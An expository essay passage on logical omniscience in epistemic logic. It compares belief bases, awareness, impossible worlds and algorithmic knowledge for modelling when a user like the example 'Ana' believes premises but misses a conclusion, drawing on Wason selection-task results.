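A user may also accept a sentence but not recognise the same content in another form. "If the results are in the scratch folder, the restart will erase them" is true in the same worlds as "If the restart does not erase the results, they are not in the scratch folder". Ana read the first version, and the possible-worlds account implies she believes the second just as much. But if her results are still there tomorrow, she may not realise that one of her beliefs about the folder must have been wrong.

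A person may believe a sentence but lack a concept used in a logically equivalent one. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who died in 1702. William could believe that England could avoid a war with France. That sentence is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it cannot". William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to credit him with a view on the longer sentence. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore make ignorance depend partly on which topics a person grasps. An assistant telling William about nuclear war would first need to explain what it was.

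Other cases only look like failures of omniscience. In another of Schwarz's examples, he is walking around in a T-shirt and knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same. He lacks a fact about the Fahrenheit scale, and the possible-worlds account can represent that by including worlds where "50 degrees Fahrenheit" names a different temperature. The builder of a user model has to include such worlds deliberately. Otherwise the assistant has no reason to convert the temperature for him.

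### How often people miss a short inference

Psychologists have studied a short inference of this kind since the 1960s with Peter Wason's *selection task*. The participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, another letter, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the participant has to choose exactly the cards that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of these four. The correct choice is D and 7, because only those cards could violate the rule, while the 3 is consistent with it whatever is on the back. To see why the 7 matters, the participant has to notice that "if D then 3" rules out a D behind any other number.

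*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments of three kinds. Some used abstract rules like this one, some used everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport, and some used rules about what people may do, such as "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". The third kind asked participants to find possible violators. The table gives the percentages for the four most commonly reported selections, labelled with the cards from the abstract version.

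| Selection | Abstract (104 experiments) | Everyday (44) | What people may do (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| D and 3 | 39 | 37 | 19 |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19 | 29 | 64 |

Each column adds up to about 100, so the percentages seem to leave out everyone who chose another combination. The success rate on the abstract task is lower among all participants. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) report that it is typically less than 10 per cent, and it was about 6 per cent in an experiment with 351 people that Ragni and colleagues reanalysed.

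*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study, in which 2,643 secondary-school students in Luxembourg did the task in 2009 with slightly simplified wording. A somewhat higher share, 14 per cent, solved the abstract version with letters and numbers, and 29 per cent solved a version about stamps on letters. Everyone did the abstract version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The correlation between success on the two versions was only 0.14, so a designer could not confidently predict from a student's answer to one version how she would do on the other, even though the same inference solves both.

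Ragni and colleagues found evidence against a simple defence of the omniscient model, that people reason correctly and then make random, independent slips on single cards. They measured how predictable the selections in each experiment were using Shannon's entropy, which is lower for more predictable choices. They then simulated each experiment 10,000 times with participants who chose each card independently but at the same overall rates. In the experiment with 351 people, the real selections had an entropy of 2.8 bits. The simulations averaged 3.13 bits, and none was as low as 2.8, so people were choosing combinations of cards rather than deciding on each card separately.

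Researchers disagree about why people choose these combinations. Ragni and colleagues favour a theory in which people start with the cards the rule mentions and look for counterexamples only if they gain some insight into the task. The news post *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reproduces a critique of that theory. According to the critique, the data cannot fix the values of the theory's parameters, and the theory often fits the data badly. The low success rate on the abstract task does not depend on the theory being right.

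Evidence about what happens after a mistake is also mixed. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reproduces the abstract of a longer version of the meta-analysis, which reports that people who received feedback on repeated choices switched to looking for counterexamples. But Bruckmaier and colleagues recount that some of Wason's participants turned over the 7, found a letter that broke the rule, and still insisted that they had not needed to choose that card. An assistant cannot assume that every user will accept a valid inference as soon as someone points it out.

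These results support Ana's case only in part. The participants had trouble with the card without a 3, whereas Ana has to reason forwards from q to r, which is easier. In the experiment with 351 people, 69 per cent chose the card corresponding to D and only 26 per cent the one corresponding to 7. But the participants had the rule and all the cards in front of them, while Ana would have to remember a conversation from weeks ago. The selection task does not measure how often people forget such things.

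### What a defender of omniscience can reply

*Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* (Yap, 2014) compares omniscience to the frictionless planes of physics, which are entirely appropriate models for some phenomena and wrong for others. The fact that real planes have friction is therefore not an objection in itself. This is a good defence of many uses of epistemic logic. If an assistant only needs to keep track of who has seen a file move, for example, nobody has to reason far and the idealisation does little harm. However, the assistant's warning is useful to Ana because she has not drawn the conclusion, and a model that assumes she has drawn it leaves out the reason to warn her.

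Stalnaker did not regard the idealisation as harmless. In a 1991 paper, he pointed out that it makes no sense for someone who already believes every consequence of their beliefs to compute anything. He still thought that the possible-worlds account of belief could survive. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, divides his solution into two parts. According to the first, someone who learns something by deduction learns a fact about language, for instance that a certain sentence expresses a truth. According to the second, deduction brings together dispositions to act that were previously separate.

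The second part handles Ana's case well. One disposition leads her to the scratch folder when she wants her results, and another would lead her to move files out of it if she were thinking about the restart. Until she connects them, she does not act as someone who believed r would, so the assistant should warn her. To get this answer, the assistant has to represent at least two belief states for Ana, each with its own arrows, but the standard model gives her only one. Each state is also still omniscient, so the account does less well when someone considers a chess position as a whole and misses the threat. Saying that such a person lacks a fact about language does not help much either, because Schwarz's chess player understood every word of the explanation.

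Levesque's distinction between explicit and implicit belief provides a simpler reply. If B stands for implicit belief, then B(Ana, r) is true, and the closure properties hold by definition, so no fact about human reasoning could refute them. The model is then correct, but the assistant's rule was using the wrong notion of belief.

Implicit belief can still help the assistant decide what to say. In Lorini and Romero's logic, every explicit belief is also an implicit one, but not the other way round. If the assistant has a complete record of Ana's explicit beliefs and r does not follow from them, she does not believe r, and the assistant should tell her. If r does follow, she may or may not have inferred it. A tutoring program could use the same distinction to decide how much help to give, since a student who implicitly believes the next step of a proof may need only a hint, while one who does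 not is missing a fact. However, a student's implicit beliefs also include conclusions that she could not work out in a lifetime.

One can also read the operator as describing what a user is *committed* to. Ana could not consistently accept both of her premises and deny r, so pointing this out would give her a good reason to accept r. *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (Smithies 2015) defends the related view that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, and that the justification for believing a truth of logic comes from the logical facts, not from anyone's experience or reasoning. On such a view, people's failures on the selection task are no objection, because the logic sets a standard they can fall short of. But a commitment that Ana has not noticed is a reason to warn her, and an assistant that treats it as a belief she already has will not give her the warning she needs.

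Closure is also sometimes doubtful even as a standard. *The problem of logical omniscience, the preface paradox, and doxastic commitments* (Skovgaard-Olsen, 2017) discusses one such case. In the preface paradox, an author believes every statement in her book but also sensibly believes that it contains at least one mistake. Closure under conjunction commits her to believing that the whole book is correct, which contradicts that second belief. More time to think would not remove the conflict. Suppose Ana has checked 200 entries in a table and is 99 per cent sure of each one. If errors in different entries are independent, the probability that the whole table is correct is only about 13 per cent. An assistant that represented her as believing every entry, and applied closure under conjunction, would conclude that she believes the table is free of errors and see no reason to suggest a second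 check.

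## Which logics let a user believe the premises and miss the conclusion?

A logic can describe Ana correctly only if it stops treating truth at every world her arrows reach as enough for belief, or changes what counts as a world. Logicians have four main ways of doing this. They can list the sentences a person believes, require her to be aware of a sentence before she can believe it, let her consider impossible worlds, or define her beliefs by the answers her reasoning procedure gives. Halpern and Pucella put all four into a common form and compared them. They wrote about knowledge, but their basic definitions allow a person to "know" something false, so the definitions work equally well for belief.

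### Listing the sentences a user believes

The most direct approach gives Ana a list of sentences at each world, and she believes p at a world exactly when p is on her list there. Her list contains q and "if q then r" but not r, so she believes the premises and not the conclusion. The definition doesn't use her arrows, so none of the four closure properties holds.

A bare list also separates beliefs that nobody would want to separate. Suppose Ana's colleague had written "The results are in the scratch folder and the job took nine hours", and the assistant had stored this as one sentence. The model would represent Ana as believing the whole sentence but not q. Halpern and Pucella add that the designer has to know everything a person believes before building such a model, so the model does not help anyone discover those beliefs.

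Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986) instead generates the list from an initial set of sentences and some inference rules, both supplied by the designer. The person believes whatever the rules can derive. The rules must be sound, so they never lead from truths to a falsehood, but they may be too weak to reach every valid conclusion. Suppose Ana's rules let her infer p from "p and s" but do not include *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from p and "if p then s" to s. She then believes q after reading the longer message but does not go on to believe r.

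If the rules leave out modus ponens, Ana can never use it, although she surely does many times a day. Restoring it lets her derive r, along with the end of every chain of conditionals that starts from something she believes, because a person in this model believes everything her rules can derive, however many steps it takes. Neither set of rules describes a user who can manage two steps but not two hundred. A designer could restrict modus ponens to premises that arrived in the same message, which describes Ana correctly but requires evidence about which of her beliefs she considers together.

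### Computing the arrows from belief bases

A list alone does not account for implicit belief. Lorini (2018), in *In Praise of Belief Bases*, therefore keeps both the list and the worlds, and computes the worlds from the list. He objects that Kripke models do not explain where an agent's alternatives come from. In his semantics, a state consists of every agent's belief base together with the basic sentences that are true. An agent's arrow leads from one state to another exactly when every sentence in the agent's base at the first state is true at the second.

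A base can contain sentences about other agents' explicit beliefs. The assistant's base can therefore contain "Ana explicitly believes q" and "Ana explicitly believes that if q then r". If the agents share no other information about her beliefs, the following holds:

1. The assistant's arrows lead to all the states where Ana's base contains both premises.
2. Her base also contains r in some of those states but not in others, so the assistant does not believe, even implicitly, that she explicitly believes r.
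3. From each of those states, Ana's own arrows lead only to states where both premises are true, and r is true there too. The assistant therefore implicitly believes that she implicitly believes r.

The assistant therefore warns her, whereas in a standard possible-worlds model it stayed silent given the same information. However, Step 2 does not commit the assistant to concluding that she has missed r. A rule that did so would also have to assume that the assistant's record of her beliefs is complete. Such assumptions are risky, as the exercise-support agent's mistake about its user's priorities showed.

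Belief bases are also compact. If Ana knows whether one of 30 files is in the scratch folder and has no idea about the other 29, her belief base needs only one sentence, while her arrows in an ordinary Kripke model lead to more than 500 million worlds.

Implicit belief also draws on the *common ground*, the information that all the agents commonly believe. In Lorini's example, agent 1's base contains p and "agent 2 explicitly believes p", agent 2's base contains only p, and the common ground contains "if p then s". Both agents implicitly believe s, and agent 1 implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes s, although s is in neither base. Explicit belief does not draw on the common ground. If a designer put this morning's notice, "if q then r", in the common ground because everyone on the machine had read it, Ana would not explicitly believe it unless the designer also added it to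 her base.

Lorini and Romero extended the logic to actions and worked through a case with a human and a robot on opposite sides of a table. A black ball is in box 1 and a grey ball is in box 2, but the human cannot see inside the boxes. The designer specifies who can see whose actions, and who can see that someone else sees them. When the robot moves the black ball to box 2 in full view, both come to believe explicitly that it is there, and the robot explicitly believes that the human believes this. The human then moves away, and the robot moves the grey ball to box 1. The human's belief base does not change, so she does not believe that the grey ball is in box 1, and the robot does not believe that she does. Unlike product update, this method needs no second copy of the model for people who missed an action.

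The case was derived on paper, not tested with a robot, but it shows how a designer can credit a person with one particular inference. The robot's belief base includes a rule that if the human explicitly believes a ball is in one box, she also explicitly believes that it is not in the other. The robot can therefore infer that she believes the black ball is no longer in box 1. Lorini and Romero's logic, unlike the standard logic they criticised, does not assume that she draws every valid conclusion, so they had to add this one by hand.

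Lorini and Romero's update can add sentences to a base but not remove them. If the human had believed that the black ball was in box 1 before she watched the robot move it, her base would then place the ball in both boxes. They acknowledge that new information can make a base inconsistent, and they left consistency-preserving changes to later work.

*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) also shows that checking a description of several agents' explicit and implicit beliefs for consistency is *PSPACE-complete* in the logic without actions. A program can do this with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description, but the time it takes may grow much faster.

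The published version of *Rethinking epistemic logic with belief bases* illustrates the framework with a conversational agent and adds operations for expanding a belief base and forgetting. Ana's assistant could use expansion to add r to her base once she has read its warning, and forgetting to remove her colleague's remark if it became clear that she no longer remembered it. In *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, Lorini argues that conversational agents need formal languages for theory of mind, explanation and compliance with norms, because machine learning alone can't give them sophisticated social intelligence. In *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments* (Lorini, 2025), belief bases also represent an agent's reasons for a belief. An assistant with that information could tell a user which two messages, taken together, put her results at risk.

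### Requiring the user to be aware of a sentence

Lorini obtained his complexity result by translating the logic of belief bases into an older one, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1988. Their logic keeps the arrows of a Kripke model and adds, at each world, a set of sentences that the person is aware of. The truth clause becomes:

Ana explicitly believes p at world w exactly when she is aware of p at w and p is true at every world her arrows reach from w.

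The clause defines implicit belief if we drop the awareness requirement. To model Ana, let her arrows lead to a single world where q and r are both true, and let her awareness set contain only q and "if q then r". She implicitly believes r, because it is true at the only world she considers. But r is not in her awareness set, so she does not explicitly believe it.

Ana is probably aware of r in the ordinary sense, because she read "if q then r" this morning and nobody can understand that sentence without understanding r. Halpern and Pucella report that the standard models of unawareness in economics amount to generating awareness from basic sentences. In these models, a person is unaware of certain basic sentences, and therefore of every sentence that contains one of them, but of nothing else. Someone who is aware of "if q then r" must then be aware of r, so Ana explicitly believes r and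 the assistant again stays silent. These models fit William III, who had no concept of nuclear war, much better than they fit Ana.

A designer who leaves r out of Ana's awareness set must therefore mean something else by "aware". If it means that she is attending to the sentence, then a question such as "Will the restart erase your results?" would make her aware of r, and the truth clause would imply that she immediately believes it. This is plausible for a one-step inference, but not for someone asked whether 8,633 is divisible by 89, who has the sentence in mind and still has to do the division. If "aware of r" instead means that she has worked out whether r is true, the logic gives the right answer in both cases. But the awareness set then records which conclusions she has reached, and the designer has to find that out some other way.

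### Letting the user consider impossible worlds

Hintikka argued in 1975 that a person may treat some worlds as possible when they are not, and Veikko Rantala developed the semantics in a 1982 paper. The truth clause for belief is unchanged, but the worlds Ana considers may now include *impossible worlds*, where the designer decides which sentences are true without having to follow the laws of logic.

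To model Ana, let her consider two worlds, one possible and one impossible. Her premises q and "if q then r" are true at both, but r is true at the possible world and false at the impossible one. She therefore believes the premises but not r. This describes her state of mind better than an awareness set does, because she has left open the possibility that her results will survive, which fits with her having made no plan to move them.

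One objection is that impossible worlds merely copy the user's errors. The designer included a world where r is false because Ana does not believe r, so that world cannot explain why she does not believe it. In the extreme case, a designer can give any person a single impossible world where exactly the sentences she believes are true. This is effectively a list of her beliefs, and it does not predict whether she believes a sentence that the designer has not considered.

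The best reply is that a designer can generate the worlds from a description the person might plausibly be using, without choosing them to match her mistakes. Hintikka proposed Rantala's *urn models* for this purpose, in which the things that "every" and "some" refer to can change partway through a sentence, as the contents of an urn can change between draws. A contradiction can therefore stay hidden in a sentence with several such words. But Ana's inference does not depend on "every" or "some", so urn models would still represent her as believing r.

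Halpern and Pucella sketch a more general method. The designer describes a set of worlds indirectly and adds a simple test that removes the worlds the person can easily see are impossible. In their main example, someone does not know which of several large numbers are prime. As far as she can tell, each could be prime or not, so k numbers give her 2^k worlds, although only one is possible. A simple test might establish that 3 is prime but could not settle whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is, a number with more than seven million digits. As she does more calculations, the test removes more worlds.

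The method also works for Ana. Suppose she treats q, r and "if q then r" as three unrelated facts, each of which may be true or false. This gives eight worlds. Her two messages rule out the six where at least one premise is false, which leaves the two worlds in the model above. The designer has assumed only that she has not compared the conditional with its parts, and it follows that she does not believe r. Once she makes the comparison, the test removes the impossible world and she believes r.

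Impossible worlds generated this way can also contain errors the designer did not plan. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members from playing. The designer might construct worlds by adding each rule's conclusion wherever its conditions hold. If a woman in one of these worlds is both a student and a faculty member, she is both permitted and not permitted to play. An assistant could use such a model to represent an administrator who accepts both rules and has not noticed that they conflict.

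This only partly answers the objection, because the designer still has to decide which sentences the person treats as unrelated. In the model of Ana, "It is not the case that q is true and r is false" gets its truth value from q and r in the usual way. It is therefore false at the impossible world, so she does not believe it, although she believes the equivalent "if q then r". Some people may well accept one sentence and hesitate over the other, but a designer would need evidence that Ana does.

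### Asking what the user's own procedure answers

Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced *algorithmic knowledge* in 1994 for agents that compute what they know. The designer supplies a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?". Ana believes p exactly when her procedure returns "yes" for p. In the full version, the procedure also takes her local state, so its answers can change as she receives information.

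A very simple procedure that fits Ana searches her memory for a sentence and returns "yes" if it is there and "?" if it is not. It returns "yes" for both premises and "?" for r. A longer procedure might also look for a stored conditional that ends in r and return "yes" for r if the conditional's condition is stored too. Designers can also write a procedure that stops searching after a fixed time, which is awkward to express as inference rules.

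Halpern and Pucella call a procedure *sound* if it returns "yes" only for sentences true at every world the person considers possible, and "no" only for sentences false at one or more of those worlds. The definition of algorithmic knowledge does not require soundness, so it can describe people who reason badly. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. His procedure returns "yes" for "52 − 17 = 45", and a tutoring program that has the procedure can predict his next mistake.

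In *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000), a finite computation also extends a person's beliefs beyond what she has explicitly learned, and the designer chooses the mechanism. If the mechanism meets certain constraints, one agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating the other's mechanism. An assistant that had Ana's mechanism could run it on r to get the answer.

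Computer security researchers can specify such a procedure because they decide what the attacker can do. In Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard model, an attacker can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he holds, but cannot break the encryption. Halpern and Pucella turn these abilities into a procedure that checks whether he could extract a given message from those he has intercepted. Nobody has a comparable description of how Ana reasons, and two users with identical messages may reason differently.

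Another difficulty with defining belief by answers to questions is that a question may prompt the user to draw a new conclusion. If someone asked Ana whether the restart would erase her results, she might well connect the two messages and answer "yes". But nobody has asked her, and she has made no plan. A procedure that represented her answer after a moment's thought would credit her with r, and the assistant would not warn her. The warning rule needs a procedure that returns only what she has already concluded, which is hard to establish by asking her.

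### How far the four approaches are interchangeable

The four approaches can represent the same states of belief in the basic setting. Halpern and Pucella review an earlier proof of this. For any finite list of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model where the description is true and the person believes exactly the sentences on the list.

To represent a user who believes exactly the sentences on a given list, the designer can store the list, supply a procedure that returns "yes" for exactly those sentences, or let the user consider only a single impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. In an awareness logic, the designer puts the sentences in the user's awareness set and gives her no arrows to any world. She then implicitly believes everything, so her awareness set alone determines what she explicitly believes.

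This flexibility weakens coherence as a condition on the assistant's representations. Any finite list is allowed, even one that contains both q and not-q, so no general principle about belief holds in all these models. Halpern and Pucella prove that the resulting logic has no axioms or rules beyond those of ordinary propositional logic. The assistant would still be incoherent if it represented Ana as both believing q and not believing q, but not if it represented her as believing both q and not-q, however unlikely that is to be true of her. A specification that uses one of these logics therefore has to get nearly all its content from accuracy conditions or from closure principles that the designer adds.

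The four are no longer equivalent if a person must consider at least one possible world. Ana as described so far can meet this requirement, because her premises are true together at a possible world. But with the calendar entry she also believes not-r, and her three beliefs are not all true at any possible world. An awareness model can then represent her only by giving her no arrows, and an impossible-worlds model only by making every world she considers impossible. A belief base can hold the three sentences, but she then implicitly believes everything. Plain lists and procedures are unaffected, because their definitions do not mention the worlds she considers.

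The requirement also distinguishes awareness models from impossible-worlds models when they represent a user's beliefs about her own beliefs. An awareness model can describe a user who believes that she believes her doctor's advice but does not believe it. An impossible-worlds model cannot describe her if she considers at least one possible world. At that world, she must believe the advice, so the advice must be true at every world she considers, which means that she does believe it.

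Adding probabilities widens the difference between awareness models and impossible worlds, because a person's probabilities have to be spread over at least one world. In an awareness model, the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true, whatever the person is aware of. If Ana is certain of q and "if q then r", then r has a probability of 1, even if she has never thought of it. With impossible worlds, a designer can make both premises true in two worlds, and give a probability of 0.6 to the one where r is true and 0.4 to the one where r is false. Ana is then certain of both premises but gives r only 0.6. Halpern and Pucella conclude that impossible worlds are better suited to people with limited resources who reason about probabilities. They also show that the approach then rules out very little, since the probabilities of r and not-r need not add up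 to 1, even though those of the worlds still do.

### Choosing by the reason for the missed conclusion

The four approaches require different information, even where they can represent the same beliefs. The last column of the table follows Halpern and Pucella's advice to choose an approach according to why the person misses the conclusion.

| Approach | What the designer must supply | When to use it |
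|---|---|---|
| Listed sentences | The sentences the user believes, or a starting set and inference rules | The reason for the gap is unknown or does not matter |
| Awareness | The worlds she considers and the sentences she is aware of | She lacks a concept |
| Impossible worlds | The impossible worlds she considers, or a description that generates them | She has a mistaken picture of what is possible |
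| Algorithmic knowledge | Her reasoning procedure | She lacks time or computing power, and the procedure is known |

When a user lacks a concept, modelling their awareness as generated from basic sentences takes no more work than building an ordinary Kripke model. A lack of computing power is harder to model because the designer may not know the procedure. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wants to know whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but she does not know or care what method Eve uses. They recommend a list or an awareness set for this case. Alice can consider worlds where Eve is aware of the message and worlds where she is not, and assign a probability to each group.

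Ana's assistant is in much the same position as Alice. It needs to know whether Ana has concluded r, but it can give a useful warning without knowing why she hasn't. A belief base is therefore enough for the warning rule, and it also yields her implicit beliefs. If the assistant had to predict how likely she thinks her results are to survive, it would need impossible worlds or some other numerical model that allows her to be uncertain about r.

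A user may also miss a conclusion for more than one reason, so a designer can combine approaches. Halpern and Pucella describe a procedure that first checks whether the person is aware of a sentence, and then whether it is true at every world she considers possible. A tutoring program could follow the same order. If a student does not know what a prime number is, the program should explain that before checking whether she can work out that 8,633 is not one.

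## How much reasoning should a specification credit a user with?

The logics that let Ana miss r allow any finite list of beliefs, so an assistant that uses one of them has no reason to expect her to conclude anything from what it tells her. But people draw simple conclusions all the time. *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Skipper, 2019) gives the example of a person in fragile health who sees heavy snow, believes that she should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow, and puts one on. Her wish to stay well explains why she puts on the jacket only if she has inferred that she should wear it.

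A specification therefore needs to credit a user with some reasoning but not all of it. Rasmussen points out that we cannot expect a person with limited resources to believe everything that follows from her beliefs by any given rule, but we can expect her to make some inferences. Requiring her to believe whatever follows from her beliefs in one easy step is a natural compromise, but it makes her omniscient again.

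### Why one step leads to all the others

Bjerring and Skipper measure reasoning in steps, where each step applies one inference rule, such as modus ponens. The designer chooses the set of rules and a number n, and a consequence is *trivial* for a person if she can derive it within n steps. Suppose a specification sets n at 1 and requires Ana to believe every trivial consequence of her beliefs. Suppose she believes q and a hundred conditionals: "if q then s1", "if s1 then s2", and so on up to "if s99 then s100".

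1. She believes q and "if q then s1", so s1 is a trivial consequence of her beliefs. She must therefore believe s1.
2. Now s1 is one of her beliefs. Together with "if s1 then s2", it makes s2 a trivial consequence, so she must believe s2.
3. The same reasoning applies to each later sentence, so she must believe s100, which is a hundred steps from q.

The argument works for any derivation, because every derivation is a series of single steps. If the rules are complete for propositional logic, Ana believes every propositional consequence of her beliefs. Raising n above 1 adds no beliefs, since n = 1 already gives her all of these consequences. Only n = 0 avoids this result, but it credits her with no reasoning.

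The collapse happens because the requirement applies to its own results. A designer could instead apply it only to Ana's belief base, so that she believes whatever follows from the base in one step. She would then believe s1 but not s2, although s2 follows in one step from things she believes. This description is consistent, but it means abandoning the idea that she never misses an easy consequence. It also gets the original case wrong, because r follows from her belief base in one step and she has not inferred it.

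Inference steps can be counted from the sentences an agent starts with or from everything she knows so far, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring considers an agent who knows every sentence she can infer in one step from what she already knows. He says that if she knows "(A and B) and C", she may still fail to know A, because reaching it takes two steps. But after the first step she knows "A and B", and A follows from that in one more step, so the example works only if "what she already knows" means the sentences she started with.

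### Worlds that are only subtly impossible

A designer who uses impossible worlds might try to keep only those whose contradictions are well hidden. Bjerring calls a set of sentences *blatantly inconsistent* if a contradiction can be derived from it in a single step. The set containing A, "if A then B" and not-B is blatantly inconsistent. The set containing A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and not-C is only subtly inconsistent, because it takes two uses of modus ponens to reach C.

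Bjerring proved that no collection of worlds can meet all three of these conditions: some worlds are impossible, every world is complete (it makes each sentence or its negation true), and no world is blatantly inconsistent. The argument starts with any complete world that is not blatantly inconsistent, in a language whose only connectives are "not" and "if ... then".

- For each sentence A, exactly one of A and not-A is true there.
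- If A and "if A then B" are true, B must be true. Otherwise not-B would be true, and one use of modus ponens would produce a contradiction.
- If "if A then B" is not true, its negation is. Bjerring lets agents infer both A and not-B from that negation in one step, so A must be true and B must not be.

The sentences at this world therefore follow the ordinary rules for "not" and "if ... then", which makes it a possible world after all.

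This affects the model in which Ana considered a world where q and "if q then r" are true and r is false. If that world is complete, it is blatantly inconsistent, so a designer who removes all such worlds ends up representing her as believing r. An incomplete world could leave r unsettled. But if the designer also requires each world to contain the trivial consequences of its own sentences, the same collapse that occurred among Ana's beliefs occurs inside each world.

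Replacing classical logic with a weaker one does not solve the problem either. The specification would no longer credit users with every classical consequence of their beliefs, but it would still credit them with every consequence in the weaker logic, however long the derivation. Bjerring and Skipper point out that a program that generates proofs using classical rules still misses consequences because it runs out of time.

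The philosopher Mark Jago accepts that anyone who is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequences of their beliefs, but holds that it is never determinate which ones. On his view, nobody can rationally assert that a particular person has missed a particular trivial consequence. This would seriously restrict Ana's assistant, which needs to make such an assertion ("Ana believes q and 'if q then r' but not r") to explain why it is warning her.

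### What Ana could conclude in n steps

Bjerring and Skipper respond by separating what a person believes from what she could come to believe. A question about the restart might prompt Ana to infer r, but this does not mean she believed r beforehand.

They keep the truth clause for belief from the impossible-worlds approach and add ⟨n⟩, which means "after some chain of at most n steps". For beliefs, its truth clause is:

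> ⟨n⟩B(Ana, p) is true exactly when, at every world her arrows reach, p follows within n steps from the sentences true there.

To apply both clauses to Ana, suppose her arrows lead to one incomplete world where only q and "if q then r" are true. B(Ana, r) is false because r is not true there. With n = 0 she cannot add anything, so ⟨0⟩B(Ana, r) is also false. With n = 1 she can use modus ponens once, so ⟨1⟩B(Ana, r) is true. The assistant can therefore represent her as not believing r but able to infer it in one step, and its rule requires it to warn her.

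Ana can reach a conclusion in the total number of steps it takes her to reach each premise, plus the steps from the premises to the conclusion. If her colleague had written "The results are in the scratch folder and the job took nine hours", she would need one step to extract q and another to reach r, so a specification with n = 1 would no longer treat r as within her reach. The designer has to decide whether such a difference in wording should matter.

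This gives a tutoring program a better guide than implicit belief. The program could offer a hint when the next line of a proof is two steps away and a full explanation when it is twenty steps away. If the rules are complete, then as n increases without limit, the conclusions within a student's reach become the same as the beliefs the standard possible-worlds account attributes to her.

The framework describes what Ana could conclude, but it doesn't predict what she will conclude or whether she will think about the restart before tonight. Bjerring and Skipper also define an operator for what she believes after every chain of at most n steps, but it doesn't predict her conclusions either. In one such chain, she infers only what she already believes, so the operator gives the same result as ordinary belief.

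### Setting the number

Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave the rules and the value of n to the designer. They note that an experienced logician may find it trivial to infer "it is not the case that p is true and q is false" from "if not-q then not-p", while a first-year philosophy student may not. The same value of n can therefore be too low for one user and too high for another.

Counting every rule as one step is also doubtful, since participants in Wason's selection task had much more trouble reasoning backwards from a rule than forwards. A designer could count a backward inference as more than one step, but would need evidence about how many.

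One way to get such evidence is to estimate a person's limits from her behaviour. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas do this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2024). They model a person as running a procedure that improves its answer step by step, and estimate both her goals and the point at which she stops. They tested the method on people's routes, what speakers meant, and moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed a standard model that attributes mistakes to random noise, and the estimated stopping points were related to players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

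These budgets measure how long a procedure runs, so a specification cannot simply use them as the n in a logic of belief. Ana's case is also harder than chess because the assistant may not know whether she still needs her results, whereas an observer of a chess game can usually assume that both players want to win. The weak correlation between two versions of the selection task suggests that an estimate from one task may not transfer to another.

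A limited budget can also restrict what information people acquire while leaving their reasoning perfect. Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev (2024), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents*, study agents who buy answers from a reliable source. In their main example, three countries with budgets of 15, 10 and 5 want to learn a fact that requires a telescope. Building it would cost them 30, 20 and 30, so none can afford it alone. The first two therefore build it in the second country and pay 10 each. They learn the answer, while the third learns only that the other two know it. This logic would suit a user who is deciding whether to pay for a database search. But Ana already has both messages, so in this logic she knows r without spending anything.

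### Facts learned weeks apart

Counting steps also leaves out when Ana learned her premises. She is one step from r whether the two messages arrived a minute apart or several weeks apart. If she missed r because she never thought of the messages together, the model correctly excludes r from her beliefs but doesn't represent why she missed it.

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo offer a different diagnosis, which develops the idea that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. They describe a person by the information available to her for each purpose, so she may have a fact available for one task and not for another. A description of Ana in this style might look like this:

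| What Ana is doing | What she has available |
|---|---|
| Looking for her results | q |
| Thinking about the maintenance notice | If q then r |
| Deciding when to log off | Neither |
| Reading a message that contains both facts | q, "if q then r" and r |

Each row can be an ordinary possible-worlds model with its own arrows. Ana has r available only in the last row, where the two premises are combined. When she chooses a time to log off, she has neither premise in mind, so she makes no plan to move the results.

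The two diagnoses differ over whether it helps to repeat something Ana already believes. Suppose the assistant reminds her, while she is reading the notice, that her results are in the scratch folder. If only the number of steps matters, the reminder doesn't help, because she already believes q and is still one step from r. If her beliefs are in fragments, the reminder makes q available while she is thinking about the notice, and she may well conclude r. The FIPA condition for informing someone would forbid this message, because the assistant already believes that she believes q. A developer could test the two diagnoses by sending such reminders to only some users.

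Fragments do not explain every failure, because a person is still logically omniscient within each fragment. A designer can add a step limit there, but must then estimate both the fragments and the limit. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) also combines explanations, basing its logic of knowledge on fragmentation, the topic of a sentence, and the fact that people can lose knowledge they have acquired.

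### Limiting beliefs about beliefs

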